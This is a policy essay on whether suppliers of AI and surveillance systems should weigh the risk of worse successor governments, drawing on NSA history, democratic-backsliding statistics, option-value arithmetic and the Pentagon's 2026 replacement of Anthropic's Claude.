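# How AI capabilities given to a democratic government pass to its successors

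## The argument and its origins

Governments buy AI systems from outside companies to search records, translate intercepted messages, match faces and summarise files. The supplier may be an AI developer, a cloud company or a contractor. Before selling, it normally asks whether it trusts the client government, meaning the one in office at the time. The system keeps running after elections and changes of leadership put other people in charge. Those people form a successor government, even if they belong to the same party as their predecessors. They inherit the capability, meaning whatever the state can do with the system, such as searching millions of records, regardless of which product it uses. The argument is that a supplier should therefore consider these later users when it decides whether to sell.

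American telegraph companies faced a version of this decision in the 1940s. According to *Interception of International Telecommunications by the National Security Agency*, a 1970s report by the House Committee on Government Operations, the companies dealt with the government over their customers' telegrams from 1947 to 1975. Six presidents held office in those years, from Harry Truman to Gerald Ford, so a company that assessed Truman's government in 1947 had assessed only the first of the six it would serve. Most of the telegrams went to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States and was not created until 1952. Between 1967 and 1973, under Lyndon Johnson and then Richard Nixon, the NSA also monitored Americans on a "watch list", with the cooperation of telecommunications companies. The Levin Center's *Portraits in Oversight* reports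 that the list included three US senators, Frank Church, Walter Mondale and Howard Baker.

### The four premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Supplied capabilities last longer than governments. The evidence here is the service life of databases and surveillance platforms, and what stays in place when one component goes, as when the Pentagon removed Anthropic's model Claude in 2026.
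2. Some successor governments will be worse than the client government. This is a matter of frequencies: how often elected governments weaken elections, courts, the press or civil liberties, which political scientists call democratic backsliding.
3. Limits on use do not reliably last as long as the capability. A usage limit may sit in a contract, a law or a policy, or developers may train it into the model. Cases of repurposing, in which officials use data or a system for an end other than the original one, test this premise most directly.
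4. Withdrawal after the fact is difficult or partial. Taking a capability away from a government that already has it (clawback) depends on who holds the system and what replacing it would cost. Programmes that governments closed themselves are evidence on the other side.

The conclusion is that a supplier should judge the range of likely holders and not only the present one.

The argument depends on all four premises. If a supplier could easily switch a system off on the day a bad government came to power, it could safely judge each government as it came. If usage limits held for as long as the system ran, a careful contract would be enough. The conclusion requires only that a supplier consider every likely holder, and the supplier may still decide to sell.

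"Worse" means worse by the supplier's own standards, so the premise favours no party. Successors can also be better. The same House committee describes the "Black Chamber", a codebreaking office that the State and War Departments secretly funded from 1919. It read foreign governments' telegrams with the help of telegraph companies. Henry Stimson learned of the office after becoming Secretary of State in 1929 and shut it down. The Army's Signal Corps then absorbed it, so Stimson's moral objections interrupted the capability but did not end it.

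### From Church to Snowden

Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat, led the Senate's investigation of the intelligence agencies in 1975. On NBC's *Meet the Press* that August, he warned that if the government turned the NSA's equipment on the American people, "there would be no place to hide". He said he knew "the capacity that is there to make tyranny total in America", and he called the result an abyss from which no one returns.

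Church explained the danger more exactly in his opening statement at the public hearing of 29 October 1975, reproduced in the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities* (1976). The NSA could monitor private communications without planting a bug or tapping a line. No statute established the agency or set the scope of its work; executive directives did both, and they left the key terms undefined. Church then turned to the Huston plan, a Nixon-era scheme for domestic intelligence-gathering that never fully took effect. The NSA had been deliberately monitoring some citizens' overseas communications long before the plan was proposed, and it continued after the White House revoked the plan. The watch list started under one president and continued under the next. This history does not fit a simple story in which a good government builds a capability and a bad one abuses it.

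Church did not want to dismantle the NSA. He called the value of its work "inestimable" and asked for law and proper supervision. In 1978 Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which requires agencies to get a special court's permission before surveilling Americans. Church therefore accepted that the capability would last and that some government might misuse it, and he relied on durable limits. The committee's vice chairman, the Texas Republican John Tower, thought the hearing had the wrong target. He held that the NSA had carried out orders, that the real issue was who gave them, and that the investigation had found only two major abuses in 23 years, both since ended. His point about blame is fair, but it is less reassuring to a supplier, who has no say in who will give the orders in ten years, and the telegram programme had lasted 28 years before it stopped.

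Philip Zimmermann, a software engineer, gave the fullest early statement of the argument. He had written PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and opposed the Clipper chip, a government plan for encryption to which officials could obtain the keys. In *Testimony of Philip Zimmermann*, given to a House subcommittee in October 1993, Zimmermann (1993) observed that democracies sometimes elect bad people and normally have ways to remove them. But with the wrong infrastructure, such a government could watch every move its opponents made. He warned, "It could very well be the last government we ever elect." This is a claim about lock-in, a state of affairs that the people living under it can no longer reverse by ordinary political means. It is much stronger than the premise that withdrawal is difficult. Zimmermann proposed asking which technologies would most help a police state and not letting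 the government deploy them, which he called "good civic hygiene". This rule would apply whatever a technology's benefits, and by itself it would forbid much ordinary police equipment.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier made the phrase "civic hygiene" famous. A passage about a national registry of encryption keys in his book *Secrets & Lies* (2000), reproduced in Huffman (2015), *Quote of the day*, called it poor civic hygiene to "install" technologies that could someday help a police state. In August 2009, Schneier's *Building in Surveillance* used the phrase "bad civic hygiene" for a decision to "build" tools that might one day serve a police state. The verb "build" extends the argument to the companies that supply governments, whether or not Schneier intended the difference. Higgins (2012), in *Bad civic hygiene*, found the line in several of Schneier's essays, on subjects ranging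 from Chinese web filters to the use of US census data in the internment of Japanese Americans.

The 2009 essay was only partly about successors. It noted that democracies were building these systems too, with Sweden, Canada and the United Kingdom rushing to pass internet surveillance laws. Schneier worried more about unofficial users. His main example was Greece, where between June 2004 and March 2005 someone tapped more than 100 mobile phones belonging to members of the government, including the prime minister's. Ericsson had built the wiretapping function into Vodafone's equipment and enabled it only for governments that asked. Greece had not asked, and an intruder who was still unknown in 2009 switched it on. A capability can thus reach the wrong hands by theft as well as by election, so a supplier considering who is likely to hold it has to include thieves.

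The term "turnkey", now associated with the argument, was in use before Edward Snowden used it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, quoted a former NSA official who told *Wired* magazine that the country was very close to a "turnkey totalitarian state" (EFF, 2012). The occasion was a $2 billion data centre that the NSA was building in Utah. Snowden, a contractor's employee who had leaked NSA documents, gave the idea its best-known form the following year in an interview with the *Guardian*, reported on 9 June (Greenwald, MacAskill and Poitras, 2013, *Edward Snowden*; transcript in Rap Genius, *Interview On NSA Whistleblowing (Full Transcript)*). He said that "the only thing that restricts the activities of the surveillance state is policy", so he predicted that a new leader would win an election, point to some crisis and "flip the switch", and the people would have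 no means left to oppose it. He called this outcome "turnkey tyranny".

Snowden added the premise about limits, about which Zimmermann had said almost nothing. He also noticed that once a person falls under suspicion, later officials can search years of stored records for something to use. His claim about limits was too strong as a description of American law, because FISA is a statute and a court applies it, but it was closer to the truth for spying abroad. In an essay for The Century Foundation after the 2016 election, a former privacy official in the intelligence agencies wrote that Congress does not directly regulate most of what the NSA does, and that even a strong oversight system depends largely on the good faith of the executive branch.

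### The handover of 2016–17

After Donald Trump's election in November 2016, the argument applied to a specific successor rather than a hypothetical one. "The powers of one government are inherited by the next", Snowden wrote two days after the vote, in a message reported by the Washington Examiner (2016). Thomas Drake, a former NSA executive, traced the same powers from George W. Bush to Barack Obama and on to Trump. *Privacy experts fear Donald Trump running global surveillance network*, a news report from those weeks, included the complaint that some people had been complacent about mass surveillance because they trusted Obama. The argument is meant to keep suppliers from making the same mistake.

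Opinion divided over the remedy. In *Why President Obama Should Shut Down NSA's Mass Spying* (Fortune, 2016), Evan Greer of the campaign group Fight for the Future urged Obama to destroy the databases in his remaining 71 days in office and, if necessary, to bulldoze the data centres. Greer evidently thought that only physical removal would bind the next president. The Century Foundation piece instead favoured filling the oversight posts, declassifying more and reminding career officials that existing limits stayed in force. Justice Department lawyers had concluded that executive orders and presidential directives remain in force until a president changes them. The limits would therefore not lapse on inauguration day, and agencies' habits would slow any change, but the new president could revoke them with a signature.

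The outgoing Obama administration did not give up its surveillance powers. *Obama's surveillance legacy*, an opinion article in The Christian Science Monitor, cited a January 2017 *New York Times* report that the administration had just widened the surveillance powers of 17 agencies. Obama had campaigned hard against Donald Trump, who would inherit those powers. An AI supplier should probably not count on a government to remove a capability before a successor arrives, even when the government fears that successor.

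In December 2016, more than 100 employees of technology companies including Google, Twitter and Salesforce pledged not to help build a registry of people by religion or assist in mass deportations (Fortune, 2016). When reporters asked eight large Silicon Valley companies whether they would refuse to help with a Muslim registry, only Twitter said it would refuse, according to The Week's *Donald Trump is about to inherit a turnkey tyranny. Thanks, Obama*. The employees' pledge covered new work for a government they could already identify, but it could not affect anything their companies had delivered under Obama. The argument is that developers should exercise the same judgement earlier, when they supply systems to the preceding government.

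The worst forecasts did not come true in Trump's first term. Voters removed him in 2020, so the surveillance system had not taken away their ability to oppose him. They returned him to office in 2024, and he regained control of the agencies. This supports the premise that capabilities outlast governments, but not the idea that misuse becomes permanent as soon as the wrong person takes over.

### How a government receives a model

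The older warnings concerned interception equipment and stored records. Newer ones concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run it. How much control a developer keeps after a sale depends mainly on where that copy is stored.

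In the simplest arrangement, the government uses the model through a cloud service. Officials' software sends requests to computers that the developer or a cloud company operates, and the government never holds the model's weights. The operator can replace the model, add filters or close the account. Depending on the contract, it may also be able to see some of what the government does with the model.

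Agencies often get an AI model as part of a contractor's platform. The contractor's data pipeline continuously collects, links and delivers an agency's records, which staff can search through the platform. The model is one part of the platform, used to summarise files or answer questions. Its developer may have no contract with the agency and little idea of what staff are asking. If the developer withdraws, the pipeline and the platform remain, and the contractor can connect another company's model.

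For secret work, the government or its cloud provider installs a copy of the model on a classified network, which may be air-gapped (physically or logically cut off from the internet and the supplier). The developer cannot monitor the model's use or switch it off remotely, and only someone with access to the network can install a new version. The contract's usage limits still formally apply, and whatever refusals the developer trained into the model remain in its weights, but the developer needs the government's cooperation to end the use. These arrangements overlap in practice, since a contractor's platform can run on a classified network.

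### What AI adds

Zimmermann compared steaming open letters to fishing with a hook and line, and scanning email for keywords to driftnet fishing. By 1993, computers could collect messages with little effort, but somebody still had to read the ones a keyword search returned. Schneier's July 2026 essay, *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged*, describes how that has changed. Computers have long been able to record where people go, whom they contact and what they buy. AI can also analyse the contents of their communications and answer complicated questions about their activities, which used to require human analysts. Schneier writes that this makes the FBI's informants and paper index cards of the 1950s and 1960s look archaic, along with East Germany's network of human watchers.

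The saving in labour matters because staff limited what a successor could do. A successor who inherited an agency of analysts needed many of them to go along with a new purpose, and any of them could object, resign or, like Snowden, go to the press. Much of the reassurance offered in 2016 relied on such people. The White House expressed confidence in the professionals who would stay on under Trump, and the Century Foundation's author wanted career officials to tell political appointees when they were wrong. If a model does the reading, a successor needs the consent of fewer people. This is more an inference about institutions than a measured effect, and it has exceptions. Engineers still have to keep the data flowing, police officers still have to make the arrests, and a model may refuse some requests.

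AI also slightly weakens the premise that a capability stays useful to later governments. A database of names and addresses can stay useful for decades, while a copy of a frontier model falls behind newer ones within months. A successor cut off from updates would have an increasingly outdated model, but could still use it to read a million messages, since the model could do that from the start and needs only computers and data to continue.

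## How likely a worse successor is, and what that does to the decision

A supplier can roughly estimate how likely it is that a later government will be worse. Several research groups count how often democracies weaken and how often they fail. Their counts disagree, sometimes sharply, but they narrow the range enough to be useful. The supplier can then use simple arithmetic to convert a yearly risk into a risk over the life of a system.

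### What the indices record

The most detailed counts come from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project with an institute at the University of Gothenburg. Each year it asks experts on each country, typically five or more per question, to score features such as media censorship and the impartiality of officials. V-Dem combines the scores into indices that run from 0 to 1. Its electoral index covers elections and the freedoms they depend on, and its liberal index adds the courts, legislatures and civil liberties that restrain an executive. Researchers use the indices to sort countries into four classes, from closed autocracy to liberal democracy.

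*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 87 democracies at the end of 2025, down from a peak of 95 in 2016. Because some countries are close to the dividing line, the true number could be anywhere from 74 to 95. The number of liberal democracies fell from 45 in 2009 to 31 in 2025. The report also tracks episodes of "autocratization", V-Dem's word for a substantial move away from democracy. It counts an episode once small yearly declines add up to more than 0.1 on the electoral index. In 2025, 44 countries were in such an episode. Of these, 28 had been democracies when the decline began, and 15 of the 28 had since become autocracies.

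The United States' score on V-Dem's liberal democracy index fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in 2025, the largest drop of any country that year. There is a 68% chance that the true 2025 value lies between 0.51 and 0.62. Only 36 of some 25,000 country-years since 1789 show a larger one-year drop. Nord and colleagues now class the country as an electoral democracy, though they note that it might still be a liberal one. It had been classed as a liberal democracy for over 50 years. Most of the fall came from weaker checks on the executive, weaker protection of civil liberties and pressure on the press. V-Dem scores elections only in election years, so the 2025 figures still reflect the 2024 vote and could not have fallen much further.

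Freedom House, a research group in Washington, gives countries up to 40 points for political rights and 60 for civil liberties. Its *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) lowered the United States from 84 to 81 but kept it in the top category, "Free". This was the country's lowest score since the 100-point scale began in 2002, according to L'Orient Today's *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index* (2026). Democracy Without Borders reports that Freedom House found declines in 54 countries and gains in 35. No country dropped out of the Free category, and the only three that changed category, Bolivia, Fiji and Malawi, moved up.

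In a commentary printed with the V-Dem report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators stand by the data but call some of the conclusions overstated. They consider the cut-offs between classes arbitrary, and the start and end dates of episodes arbitrary in many respects. They also point out that the liberal scores of 175 of 179 countries did not change significantly between 2024 and 2025.

Daniel Treisman, a political scientist at UCLA, compared V-Dem and Freedom House with two other databases in *Is democracy in danger?* (2021) and found that the world's share of democracies was at or near its all-time high in each. Democracies were also not failing at a historically unusual rate, except possibly those V-Dem classes as liberal. The published version, *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (2023), reaches much the same conclusion. In a talk summarised in Stanford University's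 *The Global Democratic Decline Revisited*, Treisman added that V-Dem and Freedom House have marked down different countries, which suggests that the judgements behind the scores are partly subjective.

Most of this dispute is about whether things are getting worse, but a supplier mainly needs to know how often a worse government takes over. The sources' estimates of that rate differ less than their headline claims do.

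### Deriving a yearly risk

Net losses give the simplest estimate of how often democracies fail. V-Dem's count of democracies fell from 95 to 87 in nine years, or about 1% a year. By Treisman's figures, the share of countries that Freedom House rated Free fell from 47% in 2007 to 42% in 2020, or about 0.9% of the Free group a year. New democracies offset some of the failures in these figures, so the failure rate must have been higher. But both periods start near a peak, and a calmer period would give a lower rate.

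Backsliding is more common than outright failure. Nord and colleagues' start dates imply that at least 13 democracies began backsliding between 2020 and 2024, among them Argentina, Greece, Italy, Mexico, the United Kingdom and the United States. With about 90 democracies, that is 13 cases in 450 country-years, or roughly 3% a year. The count omits episodes that began in those years and have already ended, so 3% is probably a little low.

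About half of these declines reach autocracy. Of the 28 democracies, 15 broke down, or 54%, but that group covers only declines still under way. Adding the nine former democracies that V-Dem lists as now recovering, four of which broke down first, gives 19 out of 37, or 51%. Half of 3% is 1.5% a year, which fits the net figures.

A supplier has to decide which of these events make a government bad. Democratic breakdown is probably too strict a test for anyone selling surveillance tools. In Mauritius, one of Africa's longest-standing democracies, the government censored the media, harassed journalists and was caught wiretapping as democracy declined. V-Dem reclassified the country as an autocracy in 2023, and voters removed the government the following year. A supplier of interception equipment would have wanted to know about the wiretapping however V-Dem classified the country.

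The client government may also become the worse government itself within a few years, so the risk is not limited to elections that replace it. Treisman attributes 76% of the cases since 1972 in which a country lost its Free status to elected incumbents, and 23% to coups.

These averages cover poor and young democracies as well as rich and old ones, which are much less likely to break down. Treisman observed on the political science site Good Authority that no democracy had ever failed with an income per head above $22,000, or after surviving for 65 years. Treisman estimated, using a statistical model, that the yearly risk of breakdown in the United States was almost 1 in 25 at its worst, in the 19th century, and the 2021 paper calls the present risk extremely low. In 2020 the political scientist Adam Przeworski put the chance that one side in the United States would refuse to respect an election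 result at 1 in 1.8 million elections.

Skeptonomics' blog post *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US*, from the same year, explains why nobody can know that. It counted 1,076 country-years of democracies more than 50 years old and found no breakdowns. A standard rule for events that have never happened estimates the chance next time as 1/(n+2), where n is the number of trials. With n = 1,076, this gives 0.1% a year. But these years are not independent trials, because the same president governs for four of them and a recession hits many countries at once. The data came from only 25 countries, and with n = 25 the rule gives 3.7%. The post settles on 0.2% to 1% a year, which is sensible but more a judgement than a calculation. Events almost immediately counted against Przeworski's figure. After the November 2020 election, Donald Trump and his allies contested the result, pressed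 officials to "find" votes and filed dozens of lawsuits, and his supporters stormed the Capitol to stop Congress from certifying the result.

A base rate is also only a starting point. The same post argues that known warning signs could plausibly raise the risk in a particular year to 5% or 10%, though it doesn't claim to know the number. An annual risk of 0.2% to 1% seems reasonable for an old, rich democracy with no warning signs. For democracies in general, the risk is 1.5% to 3% a year, depending on whether the supplier fears breakdown or backsliding, and for a country already in visible decline it is 5% or more. Any of these estimates could be off by a factor of two or three. By V-Dem's measure, the United States has already begun an episode of backsliding, so a supplier there who counts backsliding as the bad event can no longer treat it as a future risk.

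### From a yearly risk to the life of a system

If the risk of a bad government is h each year, the chance of avoiding one for T years in a row is (1−h)^T, so the chance of at least one is 1−(1−h)^T. Over ten years, a yearly risk of 2% gives an 18% chance of at least one bad government, and a yearly risk of 5% gives 40%. Over 30 years, about as long as the American telegraph companies handed over their customers' telegrams, even a yearly risk of 2% gives 45%.

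Systems do not run for a fixed term, however. Suppose that each year a bad government arrives with probability h and the current government retires the capability with probability r. If neither happens, the same probabilities apply the next year. Summed over all years, the probability that a bad government arrives while the capability is still in use is h/(h+r), ignoring the small chance that both events happen in the same year.

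| Yearly risk h | Bad government within 10 years | Within 20 years | Bad government arrives first, r = 10% | Bad government arrives first, r = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 4% | 2% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 10% | 18% | 9% | 2% |
| 2% | 18% | 33% | 17% | 4% |
| 5% | 40% | 64% | 33% | 9% |

The two right-hand columns differ by a factor of four or five, so a supplier has to be careful about what r describes. It should reflect how long an agency keeps a function, such as searching messages or matching faces, because the function continues when the agency swaps one model for a newer one. If an agency keeps that function for ten years on average, r is 10% and, at h = 2%, the risk is 17%. Basing r on the life of a model would understate this risk. Agencies replace model versions every year or two, which corresponds to an r of 50% or more and a risk of at most about 4%. The history of surveillance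 platforms, covered later, addresses how long governments really keep such functions.

How long a version lasts matters only if every new version needs the supplier's consent, because the supplier can then refuse an upgrade. Refusing protects against a bad successor only if the agency cannot buy the next version from somebody else.

### The value of keeping the choice open

A 17% chance of a bad outcome does not settle whether to supply, since the benefits may outweigh the risk. Economists developed the relevant theory for forests and wild rivers. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry in the same year, considered irreversible decisions such as clearing a forest whose future value is unknown. Preserving the forest now leaves open the choice to clear it later. Comparing the average payoff of clearing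 today with that of preserving forever leaves out the value of keeping that choice. This is the option value (strictly, "quasi-option value"), which is what a decision-maker gains by waiting for information before making an irreversible commitment. OECD's *Quasi-option value* lists its requirements as uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. The value exists even if the decision-maker is not averse to risk.

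Suppose a supplier is considering two periods, and the present government is good. Supplying it is worth 10 per period, in whatever units the supplier uses to measure benefits to the public and to itself. There is a 10% chance that a bad government holds power in the second period, in which case the system does 250 units of harm. Each period might be one five-year term, since a yearly risk of 2% comes to about 10% over five years.

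A supplier who looks only at the present government expects 10 + 10 = 20 and signs the contract. If the supply is irreversible, its true expected value is 10 for the first period, plus 0.9 × 10 for a good second period, minus 0.1 × 250 for a bad one. The total is −6, and refusing permanently is worth 0, so refusal looks better.

Waiting is better still. The supplier gives up the first period's 10, sees who governs in the second, and supplies only a good government, for an expected value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The option value, which is the gap between waiting and the best choice the supplier could commit to today, is also 9. The best option is supply that the supplier can fully withdraw. It yields 10 in the first period and an expected 9 in the second, with no harm under a bad government, for a total of 19.

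Being able to withdraw the capabilities is therefore worth 25 in this example, the expected harm it prevents. If withdrawal works only with probability q, that ability is worth 25q, and supplying the capabilities is worth −6 + 25q. Supplying is then better than refusing if q exceeds 24%, and better than waiting if q exceeds 60%.

| Chance of a bad government in period two | Irreversible supply | Wait one period | Fully revocable supply |
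|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17.4 | 9.9 | 19.9 |
| 4% | 9.6 | 9.6 | 19.6 |
| 10% | −6 | 9 | 19 |
| 23% | −39.8 | 7.7 | 17.7 |

Irreversible supply is still better than waiting whenever the benefit of the first period is larger than the expected harm in the second. With the other numbers unchanged, that happens if the chance of a bad government is below 4%, the harm is below 100, or the benefit is above 25 per period. If the chance is between 4% and about 7.7%, irreversible supply is worse than waiting but better than a permanent refusal. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, gave the general rule for business investment, which is that a firm should commit only when deferring costs more than the information is worth. A system that stops attacks or speeds up medical care could easily pass that test.

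Waiting looks good in this example partly because the supplier learns which government it faces at the start of period two, and there is no period three. A real supplier never reaches a final period. If the risk is 2% every year regardless of what happened before, five years of good government reveal nothing about the sixth, and a supplier who waits for certainty will wait forever. The OECD chapter also makes the point that delay gains nothing when time cannot resolve the ignorance. Waiting makes sense when a particular uncertainty is about to be resolved, such as the outcome of a spring election or a court case over the agency's powers. Otherwise the supplier has to rely on being able to revoke the capability.

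The example also extends to a system with no fixed end date, which yields 2 a year (10 over a five-year term) until either a bad government arrives and does 250 of harm or the agency retires it. Irreversible supply is then worth (2 − 250h)/(h + r), where h is the annual risk of a bad government and r is the annual retirement rate. The sign depends only on the numerator, so the break-even risk is 0.8% a year whatever the retirement rate. Faster retirement makes inheritance less likely, but it cuts the expected years of benefit in the same proportion. Ordinary obsolescence is therefore a poor substitute for withdrawal, which removes the system when it becomes dangerous. The break-even risk also falls inside the 0.2% to 1% range for old, rich democracies, so with these payoffs the statistics don't show whether irreversible supply to such a country is a good idea.

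The figure of 250 is invented, and a supplier's own estimate of the harm will usually matter more than refinements to the theory. The OECD chapter describes a similar result from environmental economics. In a study of Costa Rican forests, option value justified more conservation, but it mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth.

### How the assumptions hold up

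The formulas wrongly treat years as independent. Much of the risk comes at elections, so a steady 2% a year may really be 8% once every four years. This hardly changes the ten-year total, but it gives a supplier negotiating a month before an election a good reason to wait, much more than it would have a month after.

The risk of a government turning bad also differs between countries. If half of them face no risk and half face 4% a year, the average chance over ten years is 17%, close to the 18% that a uniform 2% would give. But a supplier serves particular governments, and one in the riskier half has a 34% chance of turning bad in that time. Years of good government then make it more likely that a country is in the safe half. Risks can also be linked across countries. A company that supplies ten governments, each with a 2% annual risk, has an 87% chance of seeing at least one turn bad within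 ten years if the risks are independent. If they are linked, that chance is lower, but several governments may turn bad at once.

The example also has only one kind of bad government, which does a fixed amount of harm. Real bad governments range from ones that spy on a few journalists to ones that end competitive elections, and some last longer than others. Nord and colleagues report that countries have reversed roughly 70% of the autocratization episodes of recent decades. If the harm of 250 builds up at 50 a year for five years, but voters remove the government after two, the harm is 100 and irreversible supply does exactly as well as waiting. If nobody can remove the government, the harm is far more than 250. The harm should also exclude anything the government could have done without this supplier, since it might have bought a similar system elsewhere.

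Arrow and Fisher's original result also assumes what *Quasi-Option Value* (Hanemann, 1985) calls "independent learning", meaning that information arrives at the same pace whatever the decision-maker does. That seems wrong for AI supply. A company that runs a model for an agency through its own cloud service may see requests that an outsider would never hear about. The supplier may therefore learn more from a small trial it can end than from staying away. Delay can also do lasting damage. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where money spent too early can't be recovered, but warming that has already happened can no longer be prevented. A government that goes without a tool for detecting attacks faces a similar problem.

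Finally, the arithmetic assumes that supplying the system does not change h, the chance of a bad government. A tool that improves public services might strengthen confidence in elected government, while one that helps officials watch their opponents might help incumbents stay in power. If supplying the system raises h from 10% to 12%, the value of irreversible supply falls from −6 to −11.2. The value of revocable supply falls only from 19 to 18.8, but this understates the damage because the calculation counts only harm done with the system itself. Withdrawing the system would not remove a government that it had already helped to entrench. Whether AI has such an effect is an empirical question, taken up later.

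## What remains when a model supplier leaves

In the worked example above, being able to withdraw a system was worth 25 units, more than the whole benefit of supplying it. In 2026, the United States produced some evidence on whether anyone can withdraw a frontier model in practice. The Pentagon ordered its staff and contractors to remove Claude, Anthropic's model. The removal took about seven months, and by the end other companies' models had replaced Claude.

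This case was easy in one respect, because the customer wanted the model gone and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help with the move. A supplier trying to withdraw a model from a government that wants to keep it would face the same technical obstacles as well as the government's resistance.

### The order and its deadline

US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which decided one of two lawsuits over the removal. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, among other uses, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal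 autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked for a contract permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced that the company would be designated a "supply chain risk", a legal label meant for suppliers who might sabotage national security systems. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, by 1 September.

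Many civilian agencies cut off Anthropic's models within days of Trump's order. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude the same day, and the models were unavailable at the Treasury by the end of the following week. The Department of Homeland Security told its technicians to set up firewall blocks. An agency whose staff reach a model through a website or an account can cut it off about as easily as it can block any other site.

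The Pentagon had much more to undo. Fortune (2026) reported in early March that Claude had until recently been the only AI model authorised in classified settings. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who led the negotiations with Anthropic, recalled a "whoa moment" when the leadership realised how dependent it was on one software provider. Two sources told CBS News that American forces had used Claude in that weekend's attack on Iran, after the ban, and were still using it in the war (*Anthropic's Claude AI being used in Iran war by U.S. military*).

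Some users resisted the order. In March, Reuters interviewed Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors for a report carried by Air Force Times. Some staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement because they were still building automated tasks with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay the phase-out, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Others complied because, as one official put it, "no one wants to end their career over this".

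The courts did not stop the removal. The California court blocked the February and March orders on 26 March, but it left the Pentagon free to move to other suppliers by lawful means. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a second designation, made under a different statute. It did not want judges to manage how the Pentagon "secures vital AI technology during an active military conflict" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

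In early June, the Pentagon was still testing replacement models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September, nine days after the deadline, Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). This was a spoken estimate, and it is unclear from his quoted words whether the 90% refers to users, systems or volume of work.

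It is uncertain when the Pentagon stopped using Claude. Michael also said that all the work on Maven, a platform that Palantir supplies to the military for intelligence analysis and targeting, had moved "months ago". In early October the Pentagon said it had stopped using Claude altogether, but sources told the BBC that Claude had still been in Maven only days before. Michael and the BBC's sources could both be right if Palantir moved most of Maven by the summer and left a few functions on Claude until the end. If Michael meant literally all the work, either he or the sources were wrong. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on television on 11 October that Claude had "already been replaced" (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*), but did not say when. A supplier in Anthropic's position could not have determined the date itself, because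 it could not see into the classified network.

### Which parts were slow to replace

Replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, according to a source close to Palantir cited in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Nearly all of the seven months was spent on the things around the model's weights.

The next step was to remove Claude's interfaces. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, described Claude as sitting "on top" of existing software and appearing only in certain places. Technicians had to disconnect it from each of those places separately, which is tedious but doesn't require the supplier.

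Security approval was slower. A new model must pass reviews before it can run on a classified system, and Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes many months. One contractor told Reuters that recertifying the systems that ran on Anthropic's products could take months. Joe Saunders, who heads the government contractor RunSafe Security, estimated 12 to 18 months to replace an existing system with a new one. If Michael's 90% is roughly right, the Pentagon did most of the job in about half of Saunders's 12-month minimum. A likely reason is that platforms such as Maven already had approval and only the model inside them changed. The Pentagon also had an unusually strong motive to hurry.

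An agency also needs new approvals even if it never changes supplier. Unlike a company updating ordinary software, Anthropic has to train a new Claude model that completely replaces the old one, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before use. Moving to the next version of Claude therefore requires much the same testing as moving to a rival. Frequent upgrades give a bureaucracy practice at replacing models, which makes any one supplier easier to drop.

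Prompts and workflows were harder to move. A prompt is the instruction a user or program gives a model, and a workflow chains many such steps into an automated task. Wording that works well with one model may work badly with another, so someone has to test and adjust each prompt and workflow. Maven used prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and one of Reuters's sources said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Developers elsewhere in the Pentagon stood to lose AI agents they had made to sift through large amounts of data.

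The staff probably took the longest to adjust. People who had used Claude for months knew which requests it handled badly and which answers needed checking. Kahn expected them to keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. The risk was greatest for the heaviest users, who had built the most customised workflows. Nobody has published a measurement of how long the relearning took, and it may well have continued after the last copy of Claude was gone.

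The parts of an AI system that are slow to build belong to the agency and its contractors. When Anthropic left, the Pentagon still had Maven, the connections to its records, the approvals for everything except the model, and staff who knew which tasks were worth giving to an AI. A government keeps what its first supplier helped it discover about using AI, so rebuilding a workflow for a new model takes much less thought than inventing it did.

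### What the replacements could do

Within hours of the blacklisting, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the military's classified networks. By September, people working on Maven were using OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok. Michael said they liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than either. In October, Sankar said models from xAI, OpenAI and Google were in use, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, whose weights anyone can download.

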